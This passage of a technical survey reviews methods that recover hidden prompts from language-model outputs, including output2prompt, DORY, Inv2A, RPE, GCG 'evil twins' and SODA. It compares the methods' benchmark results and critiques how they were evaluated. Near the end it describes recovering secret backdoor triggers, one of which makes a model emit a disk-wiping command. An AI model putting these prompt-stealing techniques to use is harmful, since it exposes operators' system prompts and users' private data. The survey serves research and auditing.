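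The choice of training data can also favour a new method. Nazir and colleagues compare PILS with DORY, a 2024 method that needs only partial access to the probabilities. On Alpaca prompts to Llama 2 Chat, PILS reached a BLEU of 80.5 and DORY 22.6. But Alpaca is one of the sources of Instructions-2M, so PILS had trained on many prompts of the same kind. The DORY figure also comes from the DORY paper, not from a new test on the same prompts.

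More recent work doesn't settle how PILS compares with newer inverters. Suhail and colleagues describe logit2text and PILS in their 2026 paper but leave them out of the experiments, because they compare only methods that work from text alone.

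## Experiments with inverters trained on text alone

The first inverter trained only on a model's text recovered no prompts word for word. Morris and colleagues built it in 2023 as a baseline for logit2text and called it the sample inverter. They sampled answers from Llama 2 7B Chat and trained T5-base to write the prompt that produced each one. On familiar prompts, the inverter found many of the right words but rarely put them in the original order. Its token F1 was 65.1, not far below logit2text's 75.8, but its BLEU was only 25.6, compared with 58.3.

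Morris and colleagues expected a single answer to contain less detail about the prompt than one next-token distribution. From the answer "Bogota", a reader can guess that the question was about the capital of Colombia, but not how the user worded it. They concluded that they could extract more usable information from the distribution than from the text. That conclusion applies to the inverter they trained, and later inverters have recovered some prompts exactly from one answer.

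### Sixty-four texts per prompt

Output2prompt, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses T5-base but reads many answers to the same prompt. For a hidden user prompt it works as follows:

1. Run the target model 64 times on the hidden prompt at a temperature of 1.5, which makes the answers differ. Stop each answer after 64 tokens, or after 32 if the target is a raw model.
2. Pass each answer through T5's encoder separately, which produces one vector per token.
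3. Join the 64 sequences of vectors end to end.
4. Let the decoder write the prompt, drawing on any of the vectors.

Encoding the answers separately in the second step saves most of the computation. An encoder normally compares every token of its input with every other token, so the computation grows with the square of the input's length. Sixty-four answers of 64 tokens each, encoded together, make 4,096 tokens and about 16.8 million pairs. Encoding them one at a time requires only 64 × 64² = 262,144 comparisons. In general, for *n* answers of *l* tokens, the computation falls from the order of *n*²*l*² to *nl*², which is linear in the number of answers. Only the decoder can then relate one answer to another.

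With 16 answers per prompt, separate encoding cut memory use from 29.6 to 7.4 gigabytes and made training about five times faster. It also made the inverter slightly less accurate, recovering 21.1% of Llama 2 Chat's prompts exactly, while a version that compared all the tokens recovered 25.0%. The difference is about two standard errors, so it is probably real.

Zhang and colleagues trained their inverter on 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M, making three passes through the data in four hours on one Nvidia A40 graphics card. They point out that logit2text needed two orders of magnitude more training prompts. But the target model had to run almost as many times as for logit2text, because 30,000 prompts with 64 answers each make 1.9 million answers, and logit2text used 2.3 million distributions. The bigger saving is in what an outsider would pay to collect the data, because each answer takes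 only one query.

Nazir and colleagues later tested output2prompt on two more collections, Alpaca Code and Anthropic HH. The table combines their results with those of Zhang and colleagues:

| Target model | Test prompts | BLEU | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Instructions-2M | 67.7 | 41.0% | 83.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Instructions-2M | 56.8 | 21.1% | 79.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca Code | 61.2 | 16.9% | 80.3 |
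| Llama 2 7B Chat | Anthropic HH | 17.9 | 1.2% | 42.7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Unnatural Instructions | 4.4 | Near 0 | 36.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Unnatural Instructions, after fine-tuning | 29.5 | Near 0 | 65.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | ShareGPT | 2.5 | Near 0 | 29.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | ShareGPT, after fine-tuning | 7.5 | Near 0 | 42.9 |

On familiar prompts to the chat model, output2prompt's exact-match rate is about the same as logit2text's 23.4%, within the margin of error. On the raw model, output2prompt reaches 41.0% and logit2text 26.6%. The raw model's answers revealed more than the chat model's, even though they were half as long. Nazir and colleagues note that the raw model tends to repeat its context verbatim, which would explain this.

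These results depend on the high sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, BLEU on the chat model's familiar prompts fell from 56.9 to 45.0. Someone collecting answers that other people published cannot control the temperature and might do no better than 45.0.

The printed examples suggest which details get lost. One hidden prompt asked whether it was better to clean a dirty pan by soaking it for a few hours before scrubbing or by scrubbing it immediately with a dry towel. Output2prompt recovered the task and the request to choose, but it listed soaking twice and left out the towel. Llama's answers probably contained a lot about soaking and little about the alternative. Names can survive better because answers often repeat them. When a prompt asked for a headline about IBM's plan to buy Venetica Corp., output2prompt recovered both companies' names, although logit2text usually got names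 wrong. The recovered prompt left out the day of the announcement and IBM's location, and it added a claim that Venetica was a major player in its industry.

### Prompts unlike the training data

Output2prompt did much worse on ShareGPT and Unnatural Instructions, where BLEU fell from 57 to below 5. Fine-tuning on a small sample of each collection (100 prompts according to the paper's text, 50 in its table) raised BLEU to 29.5 on Unnatural Instructions but only to 7.5 on ShareGPT. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that, by LLM Eval score, their method succeeds over 75% of the time on new datasets. Before fine-tuning, only one of their four new test sets, Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts, reached that level.

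Unfamiliar subject matter alone cannot explain the drop. Alpaca Code was also absent from the training data, yet output2prompt had a slightly higher BLEU on it than on familiar prompts.

Prompt length may be a large part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues limited their user-prompt inverter to 64 tokens, and real requests on ShareGPT can be much longer. In 2026, Suhail and colleagues trained output2prompt on 30,000 Instructions-2M prompts and tested it on ShareGPT prompts without fine-tuning, as Zhang and colleagues had done. They reached a BLEU of 34.3, compared with 2.5 in the earlier test. They describe using prompts of around 25 to 30 tokens. They also targeted a different and much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B Chat, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that output2prompt can handle ShareGPT's style when the requests are short.

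### Recovery without a trained inverter

All these inverters need thousands of prompts for training. *DORY* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the target model itself to guess the prompt, with a few examples and no training. It needs one logprob per generated token as well as the answer's text, so it is not strictly a text-only method, but it uses far fewer logprobs than logit2text or PILS.

The method relies on a pattern in those probabilities. Define the uncertainty of an answer token *s*_i as

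*u*(*s*_i) = −log *p*(*s*_i | *x*, *s*_1, …, *s*_{i−1})

where *x* is the hidden prompt. Gao and colleagues found that tokens which also appeared in the prompt had 40% to 61% lower uncertainty than the other tokens in the answer. A model is apparently more confident when it repeats the user's words. They also found that prompts were easier to recover when the answer's average uncertainty was low, with correlations between −0.74 and −0.83 on the three models they tested. DORY uses this in four steps:

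1. Show the model a few answers with their prompts and ask it to guess the hidden prompt from its answer. The guess is the draft.
2. Have the model pick out the answer's key sentence. Keep the tokens in it whose uncertainty is below the answer's average. These tokens are the hint, a list of words that were probably in the prompt.
3. Run the draft through the model and extract a hint from the new answer in the same way. Any token in the draft's hint but not in the original hint is noise, a word that the draft probably got wrong.
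4. Give the model the answer, the draft, the hint and the noise, and ask for a final version.

Suppose the hidden prompt asks for the capital of Colombia and the draft asks for its largest city. The answer to the draft would probably contain "largest" with low uncertainty, while the answer to the hidden prompt would not, so DORY would mark "largest" as a word to drop.

Gao and colleagues report an average improvement of about 10.8% over earlier methods across three models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, they compared DORY with simply showing the model five examples and asking for the prompt:

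| Test prompts | BLEU, examples only | BLEU, DORY | ROUGE-L, examples only | ROUGE-L, DORY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 15.0 | 24.4 | 48.1 | 47.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 12.9 | 17.7 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| ArXiv Math | 11.7 | 27.6 | 53.5 | 60.0 |

On the first two sets, BLEU rose but ROUGE-L barely changed. This may be because DORY mostly removed surplus words from the guesses, which BLEU penalises more heavily than ROUGE-L does, and found few new words from the prompts. On ArXiv Math, both scores improved.

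Nazir and colleagues report that PILS beats DORY by 58 to 69 BLEU points. This comparison is biased towards PILS, which had trained on prompts like some of those in the test and used more than 4,000 logprobs at every generation step. The comparison between DORY and logit2text favours DORY, because Gao and colleagues retrained logit2text on only 5,000 prompts.

### The target model as decoder

*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (late 2025) introduces Inv2A, which uses the frozen target model as the decoder that writes the recovered prompt. The researchers train only a T5 encoder with 113 million parameters and a linear layer that converts its output into vectors of the size the target expects. The target takes these vectors in place of word embeddings, which requires access to its weights. In practice, the researchers also feed the target the answer's ordinary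 word embeddings.

They train it in two phases, using four sampled answers to each prompt. The first phase is contrastive and teaches the encoder to give similar vectors to answers that share a prompt. For an answer *y* and another answer *y*⁺ to the same prompt, it minimises

−log [ exp(sim(*y*, *y*⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(*y*, *y*′)/τ) ]

Here sim is the inner product of two answers' encodings, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over a pool that also includes answers to other prompts. The loss is low when *y* is much closer to *y*⁺ than to the rest of the pool. In the second phase, which is supervised, the researchers train the linear layer alone on 20% of the data, then the layer and the encoder together on the rest, so that the frozen target writes the correct prompt.

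The hypothesis motivating the design is that a language model already contains the reverse mapping, from answers to prompts. As evidence, the researchers trained GPT-2 to answer Alpaca prompts more confidently and found that it also assigned higher probabilities to the prompts when given the answers. This is suggestive at best, because training on Alpaca could make any Alpaca-style text more probable, including the prompts. When they fed only an answer back into the model, its output had a BLEU score of 4.75. The method could still work even if the hypothesis were false.

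The main tests used Llama 2 7B Chat and one answer per user prompt:

| Average over eight datasets | BLEU | Exact match | Token F1 | GPT-4o judges the prompts similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inv2A | 41.8 | 10.4% | 65.9 | 74.5% |
| Output2prompt, retrained | 35.3 | 4.0% | 60.2 | 59.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 4.77 BLEU points matches the average of this 6.4-point gain and a 3.1-point gain on synthetic system prompts. Inv2A's lead on exact match comes mostly from ArXiv Math, where it recovered 44% of the prompts exactly. Without that dataset, the averages are 5.6% for Inv2A and 4.6% for output2prompt. Output2prompt recovered none of these prompts exactly, despite a token F1 of 93 on ArXiv Math, which suggests a small error that recurs in every prompt. A character that T5 cannot write, such as a line break, would have this effect. The BLEU gain does not depend on ArXiv Math, and rises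 to about 7 points without it.

When given only one answer, the retrained output2prompt is much like the sample inverter of 2023. Yet it recovered 10% of the prompts from LaMini, the collection that makes up most of Instructions-2M. One answer can therefore sometimes be enough, even though the sample inverter failed. The newer test had advantages, including answers of up to 256 tokens and a target model fine-tuned separately on each dataset, which was meant to make it follow prompts more closely.

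That fine-tuning also complicates the comparison between the two inverters, because Inv2A used the fine-tuned target model as its decoder. The target was fine-tuned on 50,000 prompts per dataset. Gao and colleagues count 52,000 prompts in Alpaca and 50,000 in ArXiv Math, so a random 50,000 would include nearly all the test prompts unless the researchers set those aside first. If they did not, Inv2A's decoder had already seen the prompts it was supposed to recover, while output2prompt's had not. Inv2A still led by 2 to 9 BLEU points on four models without this fine-tuning.

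The paper also reports that Inv2A matches output2prompt with 20% to 30% of the training data, or roughly 3,000 to 4,500 prompts per dataset, not counting the prompts used to fine-tune the target. The comparison also favors Inv2A because the researchers trained output2prompt for one pass, compared with three in the original work. Inv2A doesn't save computation, though. It took three hours on eight graphics cards, while Zhang and colleagues trained output2prompt for four hours on one.

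To see which parts of Inv2A matter, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time:

| Version | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35.2 | 6.7% |
| No contrastive phase | 33.9 | 6.4% |
| Qwen2 as the decoder instead of the target | 33.4 | 6.6% |
| No encoder, target fine-tuned to write prompts | 26.5 | 3.9% |
| Encoder's vectors only, without the answer's word embeddings | 16.5 | 0.2% |
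| No encoder, four examples in the prompt | 1.3 | 0% |

The third row, the most useful for an outsider, replaces the target with Qwen2, a different open-weight model. This lowered BLEU by less than two points and barely reduced exact matches. In a separate test where Inv2A scored about the same as here, output2prompt scored 29.6. Much of Inv2A's advantage therefore seems to come from using a large language model as the decoder, whichever one it is. If so, an outsider might get most of the benefit without the target's weights, and the method could extend to closed models, though the researchers did not test it on one.

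Some of Inv2A's errors would be hard for any text-based inverter to avoid. One prompt asked for a function that removes an element from an array, and Inv2A recovered a request for a function in Python. Another asked for an email to a travel agency about its services, and the recovered version asked the agency for a quote. The mentions of Python and a quote probably came from the answers. When a user doesn't name a programming language, the model has to choose one, and its answer may look the same as if the user had asked for that language. The paper acknowledges a related limit with the prompts "3-1" and "1+1", which can both produce the answer "2".

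### Training on reversed text

The previous-token inverter that Suhail and colleagues published in July 2026 does without T5 and its knowledge of English. They take the architecture of Qwen3-0.6B, give it random initial weights and train it to predict text from right to left. The training text comes from the target model, which in the main experiments is also Qwen3-0.6B:

1. Give the target a single token and let it continue freely, with no instructions, until the text is 256 tokens long. Do this for each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary.
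2. Reverse the order of the tokens in each text.
3. Train the new model to predict the next token of the reversed texts, which is the previous token of the originals. Generate fresh texts for every pass.
4. Fine-tune it on 400 ShareGPT prompts, each followed by the target's response, with the whole sequence reversed.

To invert a response, the method reverses it, has the model continue the reversed text, and then reverses the continuation. The model has learned which words tend to come before a given text, so the continuation is a guess at the prompt. The method needs only one response, and sampling several continuations gives several candidate prompts.

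Reversing tokens instead of letters or words ensures that the inverter processes the same tokens as the target. Longer training texts also helped, so the main results use 256 tokens instead of 64 or 128.

Suhail and colleagues compared their inverter with three versions of output2prompt on 100 ShareGPT prompts to Qwen3-0.6B Chat. The last row of this table shows a separate test in which they fine-tuned their own inverter on Instructions-2M instead of ShareGPT. "Response BLEU" is the BLEU score between the target's response to the recovered prompt and the original response.

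| Inverter | Instructions-2M prompts in training | ShareGPT prompts in training | Prompt BLEU | Response BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token prediction | 0 | 400 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Output2prompt | 30,000 | 400 | 40.6 | 33.6 |
| Output2prompt | 30,000 | 0 | 34.3 | 27.9 |
| Output2prompt | 0 | 400 | 33.5 | 24.8 |
| Previous-token prediction | 30,000 | 0 | 25.8 | 13.3 |

In the first row, the new inverter, which uses previous-token prediction, beats every version of output2prompt by a wide margin. Its "Exact" score is also higher, but that figure does not appear to be exact match in the usual sense. The best version of output2prompt scored slightly higher on ROUGE-L (69.9 against 67.0) and on both measures of meaning, although Suhail and colleagues claim better results on all measures of word overlap. The two inverters probably fail in different ways, with the new one getting many prompts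 almost perfectly right and missing others badly, and output2prompt tending to stay close to the original without matching its phrasing.

In one printed example, the new inverter recovered a prompt very different from the hidden one. The hidden prompt was a question about whether it is appropriate to coordinate pricing with competitors. The recovered prompt was about making the market less difficult for a product that is "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". The original response discusses the risks of coordinating prices, while the response to the recovered prompt advises the company to diversify its suppliers, yet Suhail and colleagues say that the two responses align closely. In a better recovery, the inverter reproduced word for word a request for a Pinterest campaign for the brand Semilac, then added a question that the user had not asked.

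The chat version of Qwen3-0.6B was easier to invert than the raw version, with a BLEU of 63.1 against 40.6. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for Llama 2. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the conflicting results are evidence against any general rule that chat training makes prompts harder or easier to recover. A chat model often restates the request at the start of its answer, while a raw model may repeat it verbatim or drift off topic. Which of these happens more often could vary between models.

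Suhail and colleagues attribute their results to the method rather than the choice of model. To check this, they built output2prompt on Qwen3-0.6B and trained T5 to predict previous tokens. Both did very badly, with BLEU scores of 6 or less. The output2prompt result is suspiciously low, since the Inv2A researchers fine-tuned a similar kind of model to write prompts from single answers and reached 26.5. That model was about ten times larger, which could explain the gap, but the Qwen version could also have needed different training. The check shows that each method works poorly on the other's model, but not that the reversed training objective is responsible for the gains.

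### "Data-free" and "black-box"

Suhail and colleagues describe their pre-training as data-free, which is accurate because the target generates all of the text. But the complete method also needs prompts for fine-tuning, and the 400 they used came from the same collection as the test prompts. They acknowledge the fine-tuning in their limitations section, where they call it lightweight, and say in an appendix that it mostly refines formatting. As evidence, they report that validation loss changed little during fine-tuning, and that a model trained only on the 400 prompts failed to learn the task. That failure is unsurprising for a 600-million-parameter model trained from random weights.

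The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning affects only the format. When the fine-tuning prompts came from Instructions-2M, BLEU on ShareGPT fell to 25.8, even though there were 75 times as many prompts. Output2prompt reached 34.3 with the same number of prompts from the same source. The synthetic pre-training may well be necessary, but the inverter outperforms output2prompt only when it has also seen a few hundred prompts of the type it has to recover, which someone working with an unfamiliar type might not have.

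The "black-box" claim also needs qualification. The method uses only text, not weights or probabilities, but recovering the exact tokens requires the target's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suhail and colleagues acknowledge this and note that an inverter could use its own tokenizer if the aim were only to recover the meaning. The method also requires starting each training text from a single token with no instructions. This is easy with an open-weight model on one's own machine, but a commercial chat interface normally wraps every message in a conversation format, so the target would reply to the token instead of continuing from it.

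The number of queries is large but not prohibitive. One pass takes 150,000 texts of 256 tokens, or about 38 million tokens, which a single Nvidia A100 graphics card can generate in about an hour. Output2prompt's training data for Llama 2 Chat came to at most 123 million tokens (30,000 prompts × 64 answers × 64 tokens), so previous-token prediction needs more tokens if it runs for more than three passes. Generating the texts would also take more computation with a larger target model, and the evidence for such models is weaker. When Suhail and colleagues used a Qwen-based inverter on responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, which has a different vocabulary, BLEU fell from 63 to 17.

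## Experiments with search and optimization

Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million answers from a target model to train output2prompt. Search methods skip this data collection and training. They guess a prompt, run it through a model, compare the result with the observed output, and use the comparison to improve the guess. They must start a new search for each hidden prompt.

### A language model that guesses and revises

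The simplest approach is to show a general language model an answer and ask what the prompt was. According to Skapars and colleagues, Sha and Zhang did this in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2024), using a few examples to guide the guess, but such guessing has not been effective at recovering exact prompts. Skapars and colleagues also cite PRSA, a 2024 method by Yang and colleagues that steals hidden system prompts by observing a service's responses.

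*Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) shows that a prompt guessed from a single answer can include details that appear only in that answer. Given one answer to a hidden prompt about start-up ideas, GPT-3.5 included customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity in its guess, though the prompt mentioned none of them. Given five answers to the same prompt, it left those details out and recovered more of the prompt's content.

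Their full method, RPE, starts from five answers and has GPT-3.5 propose five candidate prompts. It runs each candidate once and scores the response. Each round then has four steps:

1. Propose: for each candidate, GPT-3.5 lists the differences between the candidate's response and the observed answers, summarises them and rewrites the candidate accordingly.
2. Run: submit the five rewritten prompts and collect a response to each.
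3. Score: compare each response with each of the five observed answers by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share in any order. The candidate's score is halfway between the mean and the highest of the five results.
4. Select: replace the weakest old candidates with any new ones that score higher.

After five rounds, the candidate with the highest score is the recovered prompt.

In an invented example, one candidate's response scores 0.60 against one observed answer and 0.30, 0.32, 0.35 and 0.28 against the others. The mean is 0.37, and averaging it with the best match, 0.60, gives the candidate a score of 0.485. Another candidate's response scores 0.42 against all five answers, so its final score is also 0.42. Ranking by the mean alone would have put the second candidate first. Li and Klabjan give extra weight to the best match because a good prompt may produce a response close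 to only one of the answers. In their tests, using the mean or the maximum alone gave worse results.

RPE uses 230 queries to recover one prompt, with about 100,000 tokens of input and 30,000 of output. Training output2prompt takes as many queries as more than 8,000 of these searches, so RPE needs fewer queries for anyone who wants only a few prompts.

Li and Klabjan tested RPE on three sets of 100 prompts and report that its cosine similarity was on average 10.9% higher than output2prompt's on answers from GPT-3.5, and 6.2% higher on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. This is weak evidence that RPE recovers prompts better, since fluent but wrong guesses can also have high cosine similarity. The scores also depend heavily on the embedding model. On a mixed set of prompts to GPT-3.5, RPE scored 90.1 with ada-002 but only 71.2 with OpenAI's newer text-embedding-3-large.

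RPE did worst on role prompts that restrict what the model may say. One such prompt has the model draw whatever object the user names in ASCII characters, without explanation. All five answers were the same drawing of a cat, and RPE returned a request for ASCII art of a cat. That request fits the answers, which contain no evidence that the original instruction covers other objects.

Li and Klabjan also ran RPE on the lyrics of Taylor Swift's "Cruel Summer" and Metallica's "Master of Puppets", then edited the resulting prompts to generate songs on other themes. In 31 of 42 judgments, participants preferred these songs to ones made from a standard template. Neither original song was written by prompting a language model, so there was no original prompt to recover. RPE returns a prompt that would produce similar text, whether or not the text came from a prompt. This is fine for imitating a style,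 but a plausible result is not evidence that a hidden prompt exists.

### Was the 2026 test fair to RPE?

The search method RPE recovered almost none of the original wording in the 2026 comparison by Suhail and colleagues. They conclude that prompting a capable model cannot replace a dedicated inverter.

The conditions favoured their own inverter, which had trained on prompts of the same kind, while RPE uses no examples. Their inverter also needs only one response, whereas RPE, if it received only one, lost its main safeguard against copying details from the answer. The model that writes RPE's candidate prompts could matter even more. Li and Klabjan used GPT-3.5. If this test used its target model, Qwen3-0.6B, instead, that model may have been too weak to compare answers and revise a prompt.

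RPE aims to recover a prompt's meaning, so scores for exact wording also put it at a disadvantage. It did badly on meaning too, with a cosine similarity of 65 between prompts, while the other methods in the main comparison scored 86 or more. Its responses closely matched the originals, but this is weaker evidence of success because RPE selects candidates by how well their responses match.

The result is reasonable evidence that RPE recovers exact wording poorly, though Li and Klabjan did not measure exact recovery. It is weaker evidence of how well RPE recovers meaning under the conditions it was designed for. A fairer test would give RPE five answers per prompt and use a strong model to write the candidates.

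### Searching token by token

Someone who has the target's weights can also calculate which changes to a guess are likely to help. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, treat this as a maximum-likelihood problem. Let *p*\* be the hidden prompt and *d*₁ to *d*_n be outputs sampled from it. The search looks for the prompt *p* that makes those outputs most likely, the one with the highest value of

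log P(*d*₁ | *p*) + … + log P(*d*_n | *p*)

This is equivalent to minimising an estimate of the KL divergence between the outputs of the two prompts:

(1/*n*) Σ [log P(*d*_i | *p*\*) − log P(*d*_i | *p*)]

The first term depends on the unknown prompt, but it is the same for every candidate, so the search can ignore it.

Prompts are hard to optimize with gradient descent because they consist of discrete tokens. Gradient descent improves numbers by changing each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A prompt cannot change slightly, because there is no token halfway between "soil" and "garden". A model represents each input token as a one-hot vector, a list of V numbers with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A program can compute gradients for those numbers, but the gradients predict the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a large change.

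Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find strings that make models produce harmful output, uses the gradient only to shortlist promising token substitutions at each position in the prompt. It then tests some of these substitutions by running the model and keeps the best one.

Melamed and colleagues applied GCG to 100 Alpaca prompts, with 100 sampled outputs for each, using the open-weight chat model Vicuna 7B as the target. As a baseline, they showed GPT-4 the same outputs and asked it for prompts that could have produced them. GCG's result had a lower KL divergence than GPT-4's guess for 54% of the prompts when GCG started from arbitrary tokens, and for 92% when it started from one of GPT-4's guesses.

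The winning prompts are mostly gibberish:

| Source | Prompt | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Name two ways to aerate soil. | 0 |
| GPT-4 | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 |
| GCG | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |

Melamed and colleagues call such strings "evil twins". If the table uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical output of the original prompt is about 40 times less likely under the evil twin and more than 200 million times less likely under GPT-4's guess. The twin therefore works much more like the original than GPT-4's readable guess does, though it is not equivalent. GPT-4's guess may do so badly partly because it omits the request for exactly two ways.

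Melamed and colleagues replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown token to test whether only recognizable words such as "aerate soil" affect the output. The replacements generally changed the output more for evil twins than for natural prompts, so the strange tokens matter too.

Evil twins found on Vicuna also work on other models. GPT-4 rated how well each response answered the original prompt, on a scale of 1 to 3. Of the 100 twins, 71 earned the top rating on Vicuna, 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. A rival could therefore run the search on an open-weight model and use the result on a closed one. But a response can earn the top rating just by answering the original prompt faithfully, which is a looser test than a low KL divergence.

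An auditor needs a prompt that people can read, and this search does not easily produce one. Melamed and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural text, which made the results somewhat more fluent but worsened the match to the original's behaviour on 70% of prompts. Excluding about 15,000 tokens that did not occur in a collection of English text removed many odd characters but did not significantly improve the match. *BayesPrompt* (2026), a more recent attempt at readable prompts, uses a language model trained to process text from right to left.

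A model can also process two prompts differently even when it responds to them similarly. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier work that traced machine-made prompts and comparable natural text through a model's layers and found that the two often took distinct pathways.

### Recovering the exact prompt

Skapars and colleagues want the original prompt, not a twin. Their method, Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam (SODA), gets around the problem of discrete tokens with a relaxed search. During the search, each position in the prompt can hold a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. A mixture can change gradually, so gradient descent works. SODA proceeds as follows:

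1. Give every position in the prompt V adjustable numbers, one for each token, all starting at zero.
2. Apply a softmax with a low temperature to turn the numbers into weights, and feed the model the corresponding mixture of tokens.
3. Measure the difference between the model's output and the observed output, and use the gradient to adjust the numbers. Then shrink all of them slightly towards zero.
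4. Take the token with the largest number at each position and run this ordinary prompt through the model. Stop if its output matches.
5. Otherwise repeat, clearing the optimiser's memory of past gradients every 50 steps and restarting from random numbers every 1,500.

The low temperature helps each mixture converge to a single token. With three tokens and a temperature of 0.05, the numbers 0.10, 0.05 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first number to 0.30 gives its token more than 99% of the weight.

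The relaxation alone is not enough. SODA recovered 79.5% of prompts exactly with the shrinking, the resets and a small change to the optimiser, but only 23.4% without them, about the same as a search over ordinary embeddings (24.6%).

Those figures come from 10,000 random sequences of one to ten tokens. The target was TinyStories-33M, a tiny model designed to write children's stories, and SODA was given all the logits for one output token. The best rival method, PIA, recovered 19.7%, but it was designed for a different problem, matching a model's internal activations. GCG recovered 11.8%, despite running the model about 490,000 times per search.

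A trained inverter based on logit2text recovered 3.9% of the random sequences, but they are an unfair test for it because what it learned about English doesn't help. In a separate test, a text-based inverter recovered 0.5% of random sequences but 29.4% of short passages from children's stories when it had trained on similar passages. SODA also did better on natural text, recovering 95.7% of the story passages and 87.6% of short excerpts from Reddit comments, though unlike the text-based inverter, it had the logits.

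### Prompts that fit but are wrong

With logits, SODA compares the model's whole distribution under a candidate with the observed one. Different prompts should give different distributions, so a perfect match should mean that the search has found the original. With text alone, SODA can only check whether the model would write the same words. For each observed token *y*_i, it takes the gap between the highest probability of any token and the probability of *y*_i, and adds up the gaps:

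Σ [max_a P(*a* | *x*′, *y*_{<i}) − P(*y*_i | *x*′, *y*_{<i})]

Here *x*′ is the candidate prompt and *y*_{<i} is the output before token *i*. The sum is zero whenever greedy decoding from *x*′ would produce the observed text, which can be true of many prompts.

Skapars and colleagues measured how often an apparent match was wrong, using hidden prompts of up to three random tokens:

| Output tokens observed | Apparent matches that were wrong | Prompts recovered exactly |
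|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 48.8% | 9.1% |
| 25 | 15.0% | 14.8% |
| 50 | 0% | 16.5% |

Longer outputs eliminated the false matches, but the search still found only about a sixth of the prompts within the 1,000-step limit. With the full logits, there were no false matches, even for a single output token. Skapars and colleagues also found none when they searched for prompts of the wrong length, up to five tokens. The claim of zero false positives therefore rests on tests with very short prompts, though there is a theoretical reason to expect it to hold more widely when the logits are available.

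The text-based version also assumes greedy decoding, but deployed assistants usually sample. If a sampled answer contains tokens that were not the most likely, even the original prompt fails the test.

### Longer prompts

Each additional token multiplies the number of possible prompts by the size of the vocabulary. SODA's success rate doesn't fall nearly that fast, but it still collapses within ten tokens. The table shows exact-match rates for random prompts, with parameter counts as Skapars and colleagues give them:

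| Target model | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100% | 99.4% | 95.9% | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2, 85 million parameters | 99.3% | 97.3% | 76.2% | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 96.2% | 87.2% | 35.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 99.6% | 74.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% | 0% |

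Skapars and colleagues conclude that vocabulary size affects the difficulty of recovering prompts more than parameter count does. In support of this, prompts were about equally hard to recover from the two GPT-2 models, despite a large difference in size. Prompts were harder to recover from the Qwen models, whose vocabulary is three times as large as GPT-2's. But the larger Qwen model was clearly harder than the smaller one from four tokens upward, so model size may still matter. The two families also differ in many ways besides vocabulary.

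More computation somewhat extends the range of prompts that can be recovered. With 100 searches running in parallel from different starting points, SODA recovered some natural sentences of up to 17 tokens, such as "Kitty tried again and again to squeeze the tap, but still no water came". These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the search succeeds. A full search of 100,000 steps on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 25 minutes for one prompt. SODA also requires the prompt's length in advance, so if the length is unknown, the search must be repeated for each plausible value.

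Gradient-free methods have had limited success on prompts of similar length. *Was it Slander?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, applied a genetic algorithm to 30 prompts of fewer than 15 tokens. The better of two versions used about 96,000 evaluations and achieved "weak inversion", a looser standard than recovering the original prompt, 42% of the time.

SODA did not exactly recover any of 5,000 prompts that were 15 to 24 tokens long and contained invented personal details. It placed 139 of the roughly 20,000 tokens of private information in the right positions, including nine from passwords. An attacker would have trouble using them, because only 2.6% of all recovered tokens were correct and an unsuccessful search doesn't show which ones. SODA is currently far from being able to recover a 200-token system prompt.

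SODA is better suited to short, unusual strings that an inverter would never learn to guess. Skapars and colleagues tested it on a version of Pythia-1.4B trained to misbehave when given certain secret phrases. Given the logits of the bad outputs, SODA recovered six of these triggers exactly, each in under 1,000 steps. One trigger, "older filter then brands external", makes the model write a command that overwrites a computer's disk with random data.

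## Do probabilities or texts reveal more?

In greedy decoding, the model outputs the most probable token at each step, so anyone who can read its probabilities at every step also has the text. They could give that text to the best possible text inverter and recover as many prompts as someone who had only the text. For the same answer and number of steps, the probabilities therefore contain at least as much information as the text.

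In the "Once upon a" example, the text can hide a difference that the probabilities show. Suppose one hidden prompt gives " time" a probability of 0.936 and another gives it 0.900. Greedy decoding returns " time" in both cases, but the logprobs of −0.07 and −0.11 are easy to tell apart. Among 64 sampled answers, about four would have a first token other than " time" with the first prompt, and about six with the second. Chance alone shifts those counts by about two, so the samples would hardly distinguish the prompts.

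This argument doesn't settle whether one first-token distribution reveals more than 64 long texts, the comparison that Zhang and colleagues made in 2024. The texts diverge, and their later tokens come from distributions that someone with only the first one never sees. With unlimited texts, one could estimate all of these distributions, including the first, by counting tokens. With 64 texts, each source has information the other lacks, so the two have to be compared by experiment.

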